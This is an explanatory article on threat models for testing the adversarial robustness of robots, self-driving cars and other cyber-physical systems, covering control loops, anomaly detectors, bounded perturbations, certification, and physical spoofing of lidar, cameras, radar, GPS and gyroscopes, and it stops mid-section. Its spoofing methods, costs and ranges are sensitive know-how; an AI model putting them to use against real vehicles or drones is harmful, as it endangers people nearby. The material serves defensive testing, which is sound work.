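# Threat models for testing the adversarial robustness of robots, autonomous vehicles and other cyber-physical systems

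## Feedback loops, sensors and what a threat model states

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computers control a physical process using sensors and motors. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, factory robots, power grids and sewage works. Because such a system acts on its sensor readings, anyone who can falsify them can influence what it does. Adversarial robustness is the system's ability to keep working safely despite such interference. Engineers test for it by attacking the system themselves, often in simulation. Before they start, they have to write a threat model, which states what the imagined attacker wants and is able to do.

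*A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019) describes several real attacks on cyber-physical systems. In 2000, a disgruntled employee took over 150 sewage pumping stations in Maroochy, Queensland, and about a million litres of untreated sewage ran into drains and waterways over three months. The Stuxnet malware, which struck an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in late 2009, recorded the plant's readings during normal operation and replayed them to the monitoring sites while it sent damaging commands to the centrifuges. When an American RQ-170 drone came down in Iran in 2011, one speculation was that false GPS signals had guided it there.

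### The loop in a car and in a balancing robot

A self-driving car catching up with a lorry measures the scene with cameras and, in many cars, also radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). Perception software, today mostly neural networks, uses the pixels and echoes to identify objects, such as a lorry in the same lane about forty metres ahead. The car combines this with earlier measurements into a state estimate, its best current figures for its own position and speed and for the gap to the lorry. A planner and a controller turn the estimate into a command, such as a certain brake pressure. The brakes are the actuator, the part that converts the command into force. Control engineers use the term "plant" for whatever the force acts on, which here is the car. The car slows, the lorry fills a different part of the next image, and the cycle begins again a fraction of a second later, forming a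 closed loop.

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe vehicles in which one model's output goes straight into the next with hardly any human oversight, so an error at the camera can travel through planning to the brakes. Some designs use one network instead of separate models to map images to steering.

A two-wheeled balancing robot goes through the same cycle with simpler parts. FBSwiki's *Balance systems*, a page that accompanies a control textbook, describes the robot's state with four numbers: the position and velocity of the base, and the angle and angular rate of the body above it. A tilt sensor or gyroscope takes the measurements, and perception is little more than converting a voltage into degrees. The controller works out how hard the wheels must drive to get back under the body, the wheel motors are the actuators, and the robot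 is the plant. Unlike the car, this plant falls over if the controller does nothing. A student exercise, Automatic Control Linköping's *MinSeg balancing using pole-placement* (2017), groups it with the Segway, the Gripen fighter jet and the Proton rocket, which are also unstable without active control.

### State, estimate and alarm

Control engineers describe the plant with a state equation, which gives the next state from the present one:

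x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, u(t) is the command, and w(t) is the random disturbance that no model foresees, such as a gust or a bump in the floor. A and B are matrices, fixed tables of numbers that hold the physics: A describes how the plant moves when left alone, B how commands push it. The controller has no direct view of x. It receives sensor readings y, and a measurement equation connects the two:

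y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

C picks out the parts of the state that the sensors measure, and v(t) is sensor noise.

Since readings are noisy and usually incomplete, most systems estimate the state instead of reading it off. The standard tool is the Kalman filter. At each step it runs the state equation forward from its last estimate, which yields a predicted state, written x̂⁻(t), and from that a predicted reading. The gap between the reading that arrives and the reading it predicted is the residual:

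r(t) = y(t) − C x̂⁻(t)

The filter then corrects its prediction by a share of the residual:

x̂(t) = x̂⁻(t) + K r(t)

The gain K sets how much of the residual is used to correct the prediction. It should be small when the sensor is noisy and large when the plant is unpredictable. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), who call the residual the innovation, note in *A Neural Network-Enhanced Kalman Filter for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that this procedure minimises the mean squared error for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. However, the designer must know the matrices and the noise levels. Where the physics is partly unknown, Ma and colleagues train neural networks to supply both the model and the gain.

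Residuals are useful for a second purpose. As long as the model is right they scatter around zero, so a large one suggests that something is off. The simplest anomaly detector raises an alarm whenever

|r(t)| > τ

for some threshold τ. The idea comes from fault detection, as *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* recounts, where nobody is on the other side trying to keep the residual small.

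Setting τ is difficult even without an attacker. If τ is three standard deviations, normally distributed residuals exceed it about 27 times in 10,000, which means about four false alarms a minute for a loop that runs 25 times a second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. An alarm must also leave enough time before failure to switch to a backup controller and complete the corrective movement, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robots.

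### A robot small enough to work out by hand

A stripped-down balancing robot puts numbers on all this. Keep only the tilt x, in degrees from upright, and measure the motor command u by the degrees it adds to the tilt in one step:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + noise

y(t) = x(t) + noise

u(t) = −0.7 y(t)

With the motors off, u is zero and each step multiplies the tilt by 1.2. A lean of 1 degree grows to 6.2 degrees after ten steps and to more than 22 degrees after seventeen, which takes about 0.7 seconds at 25 steps a second. The plant alone is unstable, meaning that even the slightest lean grows, and noise always causes some initial lean.

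Now close the loop by putting the controller's command into the first equation. Noise aside, the next tilt is 1.2x − 0.7x, so

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + noise

and each step halves the tilt. After ten steps a lean of 1 degree has shrunk to a thousandth of a degree. The closed loop is stable because its multiplier is below 1 in absolute size, and any controller gain between 0.2 and 2.2 would have achieved that. The model is crude. It has no limit on motor strength, and it holds only for small tilts. The controller also uses the raw reading, so a Kalman filter would run beside it merely to supply residuals to a detector. If the two noises have equal variance, that filter's gain K settles at about 0.66.

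### One answer or a chain of them

Much of what researchers know about adversarial attacks comes from image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label. If someone alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the network labels it a speed limit sign, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph in the test set.

A controller's mistake changes its next input. Suppose the little robot stands exactly upright and its sensor reads 1 degree too high for a single step. The controller pushes back by 0.7 degrees, so the robot now leans 0.7 degrees the other way. The next reading is accurate, but it measures a tilt that the false reading caused. The lean then shrinks to 0.35 degrees, then 0.18, and so on. Feedback has made one error last for many steps while also reducing it. Whether that favours the attacker depends on what the attacker may do at each later step.

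Blocking a sensor is a harsher case. In Dibaji and colleagues' simplest model of it, the controller receives a zero in place of the reading. For the robot, a reading of zero means "upright", so the motors stop and the tilt again grows by a fifth per step. A common remedy is to hold the last signal until a new one arrives, but that does not keep this robot upright. If the reading freezes at 1 when the robot is leaning by 1 degree, the motors keep pushing by 0.7 degrees per step. The tilt goes to 0.5, −0.1, −0.8 and −1.7 degrees, and the robot falls over backwards instead of forwards.

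Lopez Pellicer and colleagues criticize the standard image benchmarks (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) because the images are static, with no feedback or dependence on earlier moments, and because robustness scores on them often overstate real-world safety. A per-image error rate does not measure how errors are distributed over time. If a vision model misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, the misses may be harmless when scattered but lethal when consecutive.

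### What a threat model has to specify

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that a threat model state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses the same headings in its guidance. For a machine with a feedback loop, it helps to divide capabilities into access (where the attacker can get in) and limit (how much the attacker may change there), and to define success in advance. The threat model then has five entries: goal, access, knowledge, limit and criterion of success.

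The attacker's goal may be to cause a crash, freeze a robot, or send a delivery vehicle undamaged to the wrong address. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across such goals, because the rate at which attacks make a task fail and the rate at which they force a chosen movement measure different risks.

Access means the points in the loop that the attacker can reach. Dibaji and colleagues identify nine, across the sensors, network, computing layer and actuators. In the most relevant case here, the attacker adds a false amount a(t) to the true reading y(t), so the controller receives y(t) + a(t). The attacker can do this without breaking into the system. *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems* (Pajic, Weimer and colleagues, 2017) cites attacks on GPS navigation and antilock brakes in which the false signal enters through the sensor's physical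 surroundings. Encrypting the vehicle's internal network does not prevent these attacks, because the reading is already wrong before it is sent.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker can observe from what they can alter. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two.

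Control engineers use "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), both kinds of attacker have access to the sensor measurements, but only the gray-box attacker sees the controller's previous state estimate. Someone who can only put a sticker on the road or a sign has much less access than either. *Optimal Myopic Attacks on Nonlinear Estimation* (2022) is more explicit and lists four items: where the system is meant to be heading, the control signals, the measurement model and the live sensor data. Its attacker has all but the first. The most knowledgeable of these attackers, in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), knows the plant, the Kalman filter, the detector and when the system will check that its messages are authentic.

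An attack on a classifier often counts as successful if it just produces a wrong label, but success is seldom so clear-cut for attacks on controllers. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues observe that an attacker on an industrial control system can vary the damage continuously, so a tester has to specify how much damage counts as success. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses two numbers, one for the estimation error the attack must cause and one for how visible it may be to the detector.

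A threat model must also limit what the attacker can do, because testing against an unconstrained attacker is pointless. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could flip bits in the network's weights or change a picture until it shows something else. Limits take many forms. For example, the attacker in *Optimal Myopic Attacks on Nonlinear Estimation* may modify existing sensor data but may not send extra readings or change the time stamps.

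A full threat model for the little robot might read as follows. The attacker wants the robot to fall. The attacker can alter the tilt reading on its way to the controller but cannot interfere with the motors. The attacker knows the figures 1.2 and 0.7 and sees every true reading. No reading may be off by more than half a degree. The attack succeeds if the tilt passes 20 degrees within 250 steps.

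If the robot passes its test, the value of that result depends on the five entries. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. A threat model makes the claim specific, so that only an attack within the stated limits can refute it, although an attack outside them may still show that the claim was of little practical use. With the same controller, the little robot can recover from a single false reading of 1 degree but cannot do without its tilt sensor.

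Ordinary testing does not establish whether a system can withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker, unlike a random fault, can study how the system works and search for it. For the same reason, passing a test is weak evidence of robustness if the testers ran only standard attacks and did not adapt them to the system's defence.

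### Four ways to limit the attacker

Researchers disagree most about how to limit the attacks a threat model allows. Some require that no input differ from the true one by more than a fixed amount. Others allow only what light, sound, radio waves or printed patterns can make a real sensor register. Many control theorists allow false readings of any size, as long as the plant's dynamics permit them and the anomaly detector raises no alarm. Risk analysts count only attacks that somebody has both the motive and the means to carry out.

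## The view that the perturbation should be bounded in size

In the threat model for the balancing robot, no reading could be off by more than half a degree. Limits of this kind come from research on image classifiers. The tester sets a maximum size for changes to the input, called the budget, and allows every change within it, regardless of how an attacker might make the change.

### The worst change within the budget

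A norm measures the size of a change to an image by combining the changes to all its pixels into one number. Researchers on images mostly use the maximum norm, or L∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, so a large change to one pixel leaves less budget for changing the others. The changed images that fit within the budget form a norm ball around the original.

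Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L∞ budget by the precision of the sensor. An eight-bit image discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not change its answer because of a smaller change. They also explained why neural networks do change their answers. Suppose one unit adds up 3,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers the others by the same amount moves the sum by almost 12. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and move it by about 0.2. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, and the difference grows with the number of pixels.

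For a real network, the gradient of the loss (the number that measures how wrong the output is) shows which way to shift each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in that direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

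Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the input, y for the right answer, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training a network to withstand it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximated it by projected gradient ascent:

x ← Π( x + α sign(∇L) )

Each round takes a small step of size α uphill, and Π then moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside. The search usually starts from several random points.

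This search finds harmful changes but cannot prove that no worse one exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and got very similar losses every time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with higher loss might remain. Under attack, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

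### A budget at every time step

Many robot controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. The learned controller is a policy, a rule that maps each observed state to an action or to probabilities of actions. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an attacker to this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker replaces the true state s at every step with a false one from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. In their experiments B(s) is an L∞ ball. The same bound applies at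 every step, so a smaller perturbation at one step does not allow a larger one later.

For a fixed policy π, the value Ṽ of each state under the worst possible attacker satisfies an equation that can be solved by repeated substitution:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E [ r + γ Ṽ(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(ŝ)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and γ a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The attacker chooses the false state ŝ that leads to the lowest long-term reward, even if another would cause a bigger mistake now. A computer can solve this exactly for small systems. For larger ones, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too, and alternates between improving the attacker and the policy.

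Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, and that a policy that randomises its actions can outperform every deterministic one. They also proved that an attack lowers a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest shift it can cause in the action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, however, this constant is almost 20,000 times the largest reward, while the discounted value of a whole episode cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The bound is therefore uninformative unless attacks shift the probabilities by less than about 1%. Zhang and colleagues use it to guide training, by penalising policies whose actions change a lot within B(s).

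Their experiments also show how much the choice of attack matters. A standard policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored about 3,170 points without interference and 2,915 under random noise within the budget. An older gradient attack reduced the score to 1,799, and the strongest new attack reduced it to 734. Policies trained with the penalty still scored between 1,200 and 1,400 under the strongest attack. On a simulated inverted pendulum, which is similar to the balancing robot, a standard policy fell from 1,000 points to 92, while one policy trained with the penalty still scored 1,000. Training only on attacked readings, which works for classifiers, failed here. A Hopper policy that was attacked during half of its training scored only 174 points even without an attack.

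### Why limit size at all

The main attraction of a size limit is that testers do not have to predict how an attack will work, so they need no list of known attacks, which would go out of date. A policy that withstands every error of up to 0.1 also withstands a worn sensor, a badly calibrated one, and an attack that nobody has invented yet, so long as the resulting error stays within 0.1. The test is also easy to repeat, since two laboratories that use the same network, norm, budget and search procedure can compare their results directly. Training a policy to withstand bounded errors may also improve its performance when there is no attacker. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, one of the penalised policies earned about 6,600 points in undisturbed runs, against 5,300 for the standard one.

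Critics reply that real attackers do not add tiny numbers to every reading. That is mostly true, but it matters less if one treats the budget as a tolerance, like the load rating of a bridge, rather than as a description of an attacker. A harder problem for this view is that the guarantee covers all errors within the budget, while a gradient search tries only some of them, so establishing the guarantee requires a proof.

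### A certificate for the balancing robot

For the little robot the proof is short. A false amount a(t) in the reading adds a push of −0.7 a(t) to the closed loop, so without noise

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − 0.7 a(t)

Let the sensor error be at most 0.1 degrees. Each step halves the old tilt and adds at most 0.07, so a robot that starts upright can never lean further than

0.07 + 0.035 + 0.0175 + … = 0.7 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.14 degrees

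The attacker can get as close to this limit as they like by making every reading 0.1 degrees wrong in the same direction. The tilt then grows to 0.07, 0.105, 0.1225 degrees and so on. With the half-degree budget of the earlier threat model, the limit is 0.7 degrees. The attacker needed 20 degrees, so we know without a simulation that the robot passes that test.

The limit depends on the controller as well as the sensor. If the gain is k instead of 0.7, it becomes 0.1k / (1 − |1.2 − k|):

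| Controller gain | Tilt caused by one false reading | Largest tilt if every reading may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.025° | 0.50° |
| 0.7 | 0.07° | 0.14° |
| 1.2 | 0.12° | 0.12° |
| 2.1 | 0.21° | 2.10° |

The controller in the first row reacts least to any single false reading, but it corrects so slowly that the errors add up to twenty times that amount. The controller in the last row overcorrects, so an attacker can drive it back and forth by alternating the sign of the error. A test that falsifies one reading at a time reveals neither weakness.

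### Certificates for networks and policies

When a neural network is part of the control loop, the first task is to bound its output. Verification programs work layer by layer, enclosing each nonlinear function between two straight lines and carrying the resulting upper and lower bounds forward. This gives a guarantee such as "for every input in this ball, the steering command lies between −2 and 3 degrees". If the range is too wide to be useful, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The computed range always contains the true range but may be wider, so a failure to certify the network does not mean that it is unsafe.

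A network can withstand an attack even when its robustness can't be certified. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 1/255. Under attack, a standard network's score fell from a perfect 21 to −21. One of their robust networks still scored 21, but the verification program could not guarantee any of its actions.

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the answer that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if one answer wins clearly enough, no change within a certain L2 distance can overturn it, a result that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states briefly. The proof works because noise hides small shifts. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker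 moves the input by ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 20 percentage points when ε is half of σ, 68 when it is twice σ, and 95 when it is four times σ.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the idea to whole episodes, which is harder because the attacker can watch what happens and adapt. The proof handles this by showing that the bound only has to consider an attacker who spends the entire budget at the first step. To compute the guarantee, the tester runs the noisy policy many times and records how often the total reward exceeds each of several thresholds. The tester then lowers those frequencies by as much as an attacker could and adds them up to get a minimum expected reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes this procedure and trains policies to do well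 on it.

These guarantees use a different budget from the one in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the norm of all the errors in an episode taken together. For the balancing robot, an L2 budget of 0.1 over 250 steps would allow one reading to be wrong by 0.1 degrees, or all of them by 0.006. A certificate for a total of 0.1 is therefore much weaker than one for 0.1 per step. Li and colleagues tested simulated moon landings with a noise level of 0.05. At that level, the formula above allows a total budget of 0.2 to change the chance of a safe landing by 95 percentage points, which leaves hardly any guarantee. More noise would strengthen the certificate, but the policy would have to fly on worse readings. Li and colleagues found that training policies to be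 averse to risk usually raised the guaranteed minimum, most of all at large budgets, until the policies became too cautious.

### Carrying the bound round the loop

A smoothed policy's certificate applies to average reward. To show that an aircraft never leaves the runway, engineers instead use reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system could reach under any allowed sequence of errors. If that set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe for the period examined.

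It is hard to keep the set from growing too large. Suppose an analyst of the little robot bounds the plant and the controller separately and then adds the two results. The plant multiplies the tilt by up to 1.2, and the controller contributes up to 0.7 times the tilt. Adding them ignores the fact that the controller always pushes against the lean, so the bound grows by a factor of 1.9 at every step. After ten steps it permits a tilt of 48 degrees, though the true limit is 0.14 degrees. Much of the research on verification aims to prevent this kind of overestimate.

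*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes the controller in the equations of the plant, so that an attacker can choose only the perception error and disturbances such as wind. The method works backwards from the dangerous states to find every starting state from which some sequence of errors leads to one. In one case, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. The model has three state variables, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal based the error bound on the network's measured errors on simulated runway images, and proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with a bound wide enough to cover 99.68% of them. The proof failed when the bound was widened to cover 99.7%. Because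 the analysis is exact for this simple controller, it also produced a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. With other controller gains, the aircraft stayed safe under the wider bound.

In the same work, a simulated rover drove around obstacles in the dark. Lin and colleagues' analysis found many unsafe points that were missed by testing 10,000 random error sequences from each starting point. In a simpler version of the task, an older verification tool produced danger zones 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from their analysis. Their method is more precise, but it works on a grid that grows quickly with the number of variables. With about 100 grid points for each variable, three variables need a million points, and the twelve that describe a drone in flight would need about 10²⁴.

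Other tools bound the system without a grid over the whole state space, and their results show roughly what was possible in 2026. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested their program CLIPPER on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables. In four of these the property to be proved is false, so the program could only compute the reachable set. It certified six of the other eight, more than any rival. The largest problems it certified had six variables, and one of these, a cruise control system over 50 time steps, took half a second. No tool certified a 12-variable quadrotor or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables, so size is not the only obstacle. The controllers in these problems also read the exact state, and a sensor error at every step would add more unknowns. To tighten the results, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in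 *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine a forward analysis from the starting states with a backward one from the goal or the danger zone.

Systems that rely on cameras are harder to verify, because no equation says what image a given state will produce. The usual remedy is to train a second network to generate the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett verified an emergency braking system that uses images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38% undecided. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time. Most of the failures probably have little to do with the camera. The simulated car can slow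 by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so in about 32% of the starting states it could not stop in time even with perfect vision.

With colour images they settled just over 80% of the cells. Their image-drawing network for this version takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, so the budget limits those conditions, which is more meaningful than limiting individual pixels. The conditions may change freely from one step to the next. But the proof applies to the drawn images, and no theorem connects them to a real camera's images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has a weaker requirement for the stand-in. Its images need not look right as long as they lead the controller to the same action, though that still has to be established.

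### How large the budget should be

A proof of robustness to perturbations of up to 0.1 is of little use if real errors reach 0.2, and the mathematics doesn't determine which bound to choose. Sensor precision was the original basis for choosing one, but soon proved too narrow a justification. Goodfellow and colleagues used a bound of about 0.007 for photographs, which matches the smallest step of an eight-bit image, but 0.25 for handwritten digits, because people can still read the perturbed digits. Human perception can't be used in this way to set a bound for gyroscope readings. Zhang and colleagues rescaled all state variables to a common range and used a different bound for each simulated robot, from 0.05 to 1.5. A rescaled bound of 0.075 may suit a joint angle but make no sense for a speed, and it is hard to tell what fault or attack it represents.

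Lin and colleagues' method of setting the budget from measured errors is better justified, at least for ordinary faults. But an attacker need not stay within the errors found in a set of test images. A tester also can't determine from a budget whether an anomaly detector would notice the attack.

Feedback creates a further problem, because errors in a control task can add up over an episode, as they do for the sluggish controller in the table. The same error can also be harmless at one moment and fatal at another, whereas for a classifier, a budget that is small for one image is small for all of them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot can lose nearly all its sensor information in open terrain and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing practically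 impossible, however long the robot trains.

If the budget is too large, no controller can succeed, so the test can't distinguish good controllers from bad ones. For the little robot, a budget of 17 degrees is too large if the robot may start with a lean of 17 degrees to either side. The attacker can make both starting positions read as zero, so any controller must respond to both with the same command. The lean grows by a fifth in one step, and whatever the command is, the robot ends up leaning by more than 20 degrees in at least one of the two cases.

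Schott and colleagues propose to vary the strength of the attack from state to state. They compare the best return a policy could achieve without an attack with the best it could achieve under the worst attack, and require the attack to leave a fraction α of the difference achievable. If those returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.3, a return of at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 must remain achievable. In a small grid world, a standard method that planned for the worst case with a large budget became so cautious that it avoided the route to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. In larger tasks, a neural network estimates how strong the attack may be in each state, and intermediate values of α produced policies that coped with a wider range of attacks than policies trained with a fixed budget.

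This is a sensible way to train a robot, but it loses part of the size limit's appeal for testing. The permitted error now depends on the task, the state and a learned estimate of future reward, so another laboratory can no longer reproduce the test from a norm and a size limit alone. It also restricts the attacker most on the bridge, where a real attacker would have the most reason to strike.

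## The view that the attacker should be limited by sensor physics

Many security researchers want a threat model to allow any sensor error, however large, that an attacker could cause with a real signal, and no others. An attacker with a laser or a printer can't shift every reading by a tenth of a degree, but may well be able to make a car detect a wall that isn't there or cover half a road sign with a strange pattern. No sensible limit on the size of changes would allow ones that large.

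### A feasible set in place of a ball

Under a size budget the false reading is y + δ, where δ may be anything up to ε. Under a physical threat model it is the output of a transformation:

y′ = T(y, p), with p in P

Here p contains the variables the attacker controls, such as the timing of laser pulses or the colours of a poster. P is the set of values of p that physics and equipment permit, and T computes the resulting sensor reading.

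Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, built an early threat model of this kind. A lidar fires a laser pulse, measures the time t until the echo returns, and computes the distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light. One nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres. Sweeping the laser around yields a point cloud, a set of thousands of measured points in space. Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as real, which for a lidar means extra laser pulses. On one common model, the VLP-16, Cao and colleagues could reliably create about 60 false points in a sector 8 degrees wide. They could move these points nearer or further, up or down, and around the car. In simplified notation, their attack was

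min over s in A of L( x ⊕ F(s) )

where s is a set of false points, A contains every set they had found achievable, F converts points into the features that the car's object detector uses, x holds the features of the real scene, and L is low when the detector reports an obstacle.

The symbol ⊕ stands for merging rather than simple addition. The detector divides the ground into cells and records features of each cell, including the number of points and their mean height. If a cell holds three real points with a mean height of 0.2 metres and the attacker adds five at 1.4 metres, the count rises to eight and the mean to 0.95 metres. The attacker cannot choose these two features independently, although a budget on the size of feature changes would allow it.

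Moving a point from 50 metres to 5 changes the reading by 45 metres. An L∞ budget that permitted this would also let the attacker move every other point by 45 metres, and nobody could build a car that drives on such readings. The physical set permits the same change but confines it to about 2% of the horizontal view. The best argument for the approach is that it lets testers include severe attacks without making the test impossible to pass.

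### Cameras and printed patterns

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so an attacker outside the car can change the scene or add light to it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) mentions patches and stickers on traffic signs, and infrared patterns that cameras register but people cannot see. Projected light can only make a surface brighter, and it has to compete with daylight. Printed patches and stickers can also make a surface darker, but only where the attacker can attach them and only in colours a printer can produce. Stickers cost less than $100 and light projection up to $1,000, according to *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey of sensor spoofing by Xu, Han and colleagues.

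An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern that misleads a vision model. Its area is limited, but its contrast is not, so it may change the pixels it covers from black to white. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with a patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. Geometry limits how much of the image a patch can cover. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square sign 60 centimetres wide is 60 pixels across at a distance of 10 metres and fills 0.36% of a one-million-pixel image. At 50 metres, it is 12 pixels across and fills 0.014%.

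A pattern optimised for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves, because the colours shift and neighbouring details blur together. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, which they called expectation over transformation:

max over p in P of E over t [ L( θ, M(x, p, t), y ) ]

Here p is the pattern, and t is a random set of viewing conditions such as distance, angle, lighting and printing error. M produces the image the camera would take of scene x under those conditions with the pattern in it. As before, θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its loss on the right answer y. This is the inner maximum that Mądry and colleagues used, except that printable patterns replace the norm ball and the attacker maximises an average. The optimiser draws many conditions at random, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that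 raises the average loss most. Details that only matter from one viewpoint cancel out. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

The threat model should include the range of t, because a patch that works between 5 and 10 metres may fail at 50 metres, where each pixel covers 5 centimetres of the sign. A test's results also depend on how closely M imitates real printing and lighting.

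For a moving car, the average used in expectation over transformation has the same weakness as a per-image error rate, because it ignores when the errors occur. It can give the same score to a patch that fools the detector only in distant frames and one that fools it only in near frames. The first may leave the car time to detect the sign, while the second may hide the sign when the car should be braking.

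### Radar and satellite positioning

Most car radars send out radio waves in repeated sweeps of steadily rising frequency and compare each echo with the wave they are sending at that moment. The difference in frequency grows with the distance the echo has travelled, so the radar can use it to calculate how far away an object is. It gets speed from changes between one sweep and the next, and direction by comparing the echo at several antennas. An attacker can send a false echo to create an object with a chosen distance and speed, or send noise to hide a real one.

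Transmit power rarely limits the attacker. A radar echo travels out and back, so it weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the attacker's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If a car 50 metres away has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, the signal from an attacker at the same distance, using the same transmitter and antenna as the radar, would arrive about 3,000 times as strong as the car's echo.

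Timing is a tighter limit, because the false signal has to follow the radar's sweep and, as with lidar, an error of one nanosecond moves the false object by 15 centimetres. Direction also limits the attacker, because the signal comes from wherever the attacker's antenna is. Xu and colleagues estimate that radar spoofing equipment costs more than $1,000 and has a range of more than 5 metres. Ultrasonic parking sensors can be deceived for under $100, but only from within 5 metres.

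A satellite navigation receiver computes its position and clock error from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The satellites are some 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are faint, so a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger. Civilian GPS signals also carry no proof of origin. When an attacker broadcasts false signals, the receiver loses track of the satellites and locks onto the false signals, and the attacker can then change the computed position. A one-microsecond error in an arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Unlike a lidar attack, which affects one sector, this attack falsifies the entire position at once.

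Xu and colleagues cite a successful GPS spoofing attack on self-driving cars with a pen-sized device that cost $223, and others from about 40 metres away. Professional GPS simulators cost $20,000 to $50,000. A single transmitter still sends all its fake satellite signals from the same direction, which a receiver with several antennas can detect. The method is also useless indoors, where robots do not rely on GPS.

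### Gyroscopes and signals that the sensor was not built for

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in drones and robots contain tiny masses on springs. When the robot moves, the masses lag behind, and a circuit measures the lag. Loud sound near the masses' natural frequency can shake them too. This produces a false reading that oscillates much faster than any real movement of the robot.

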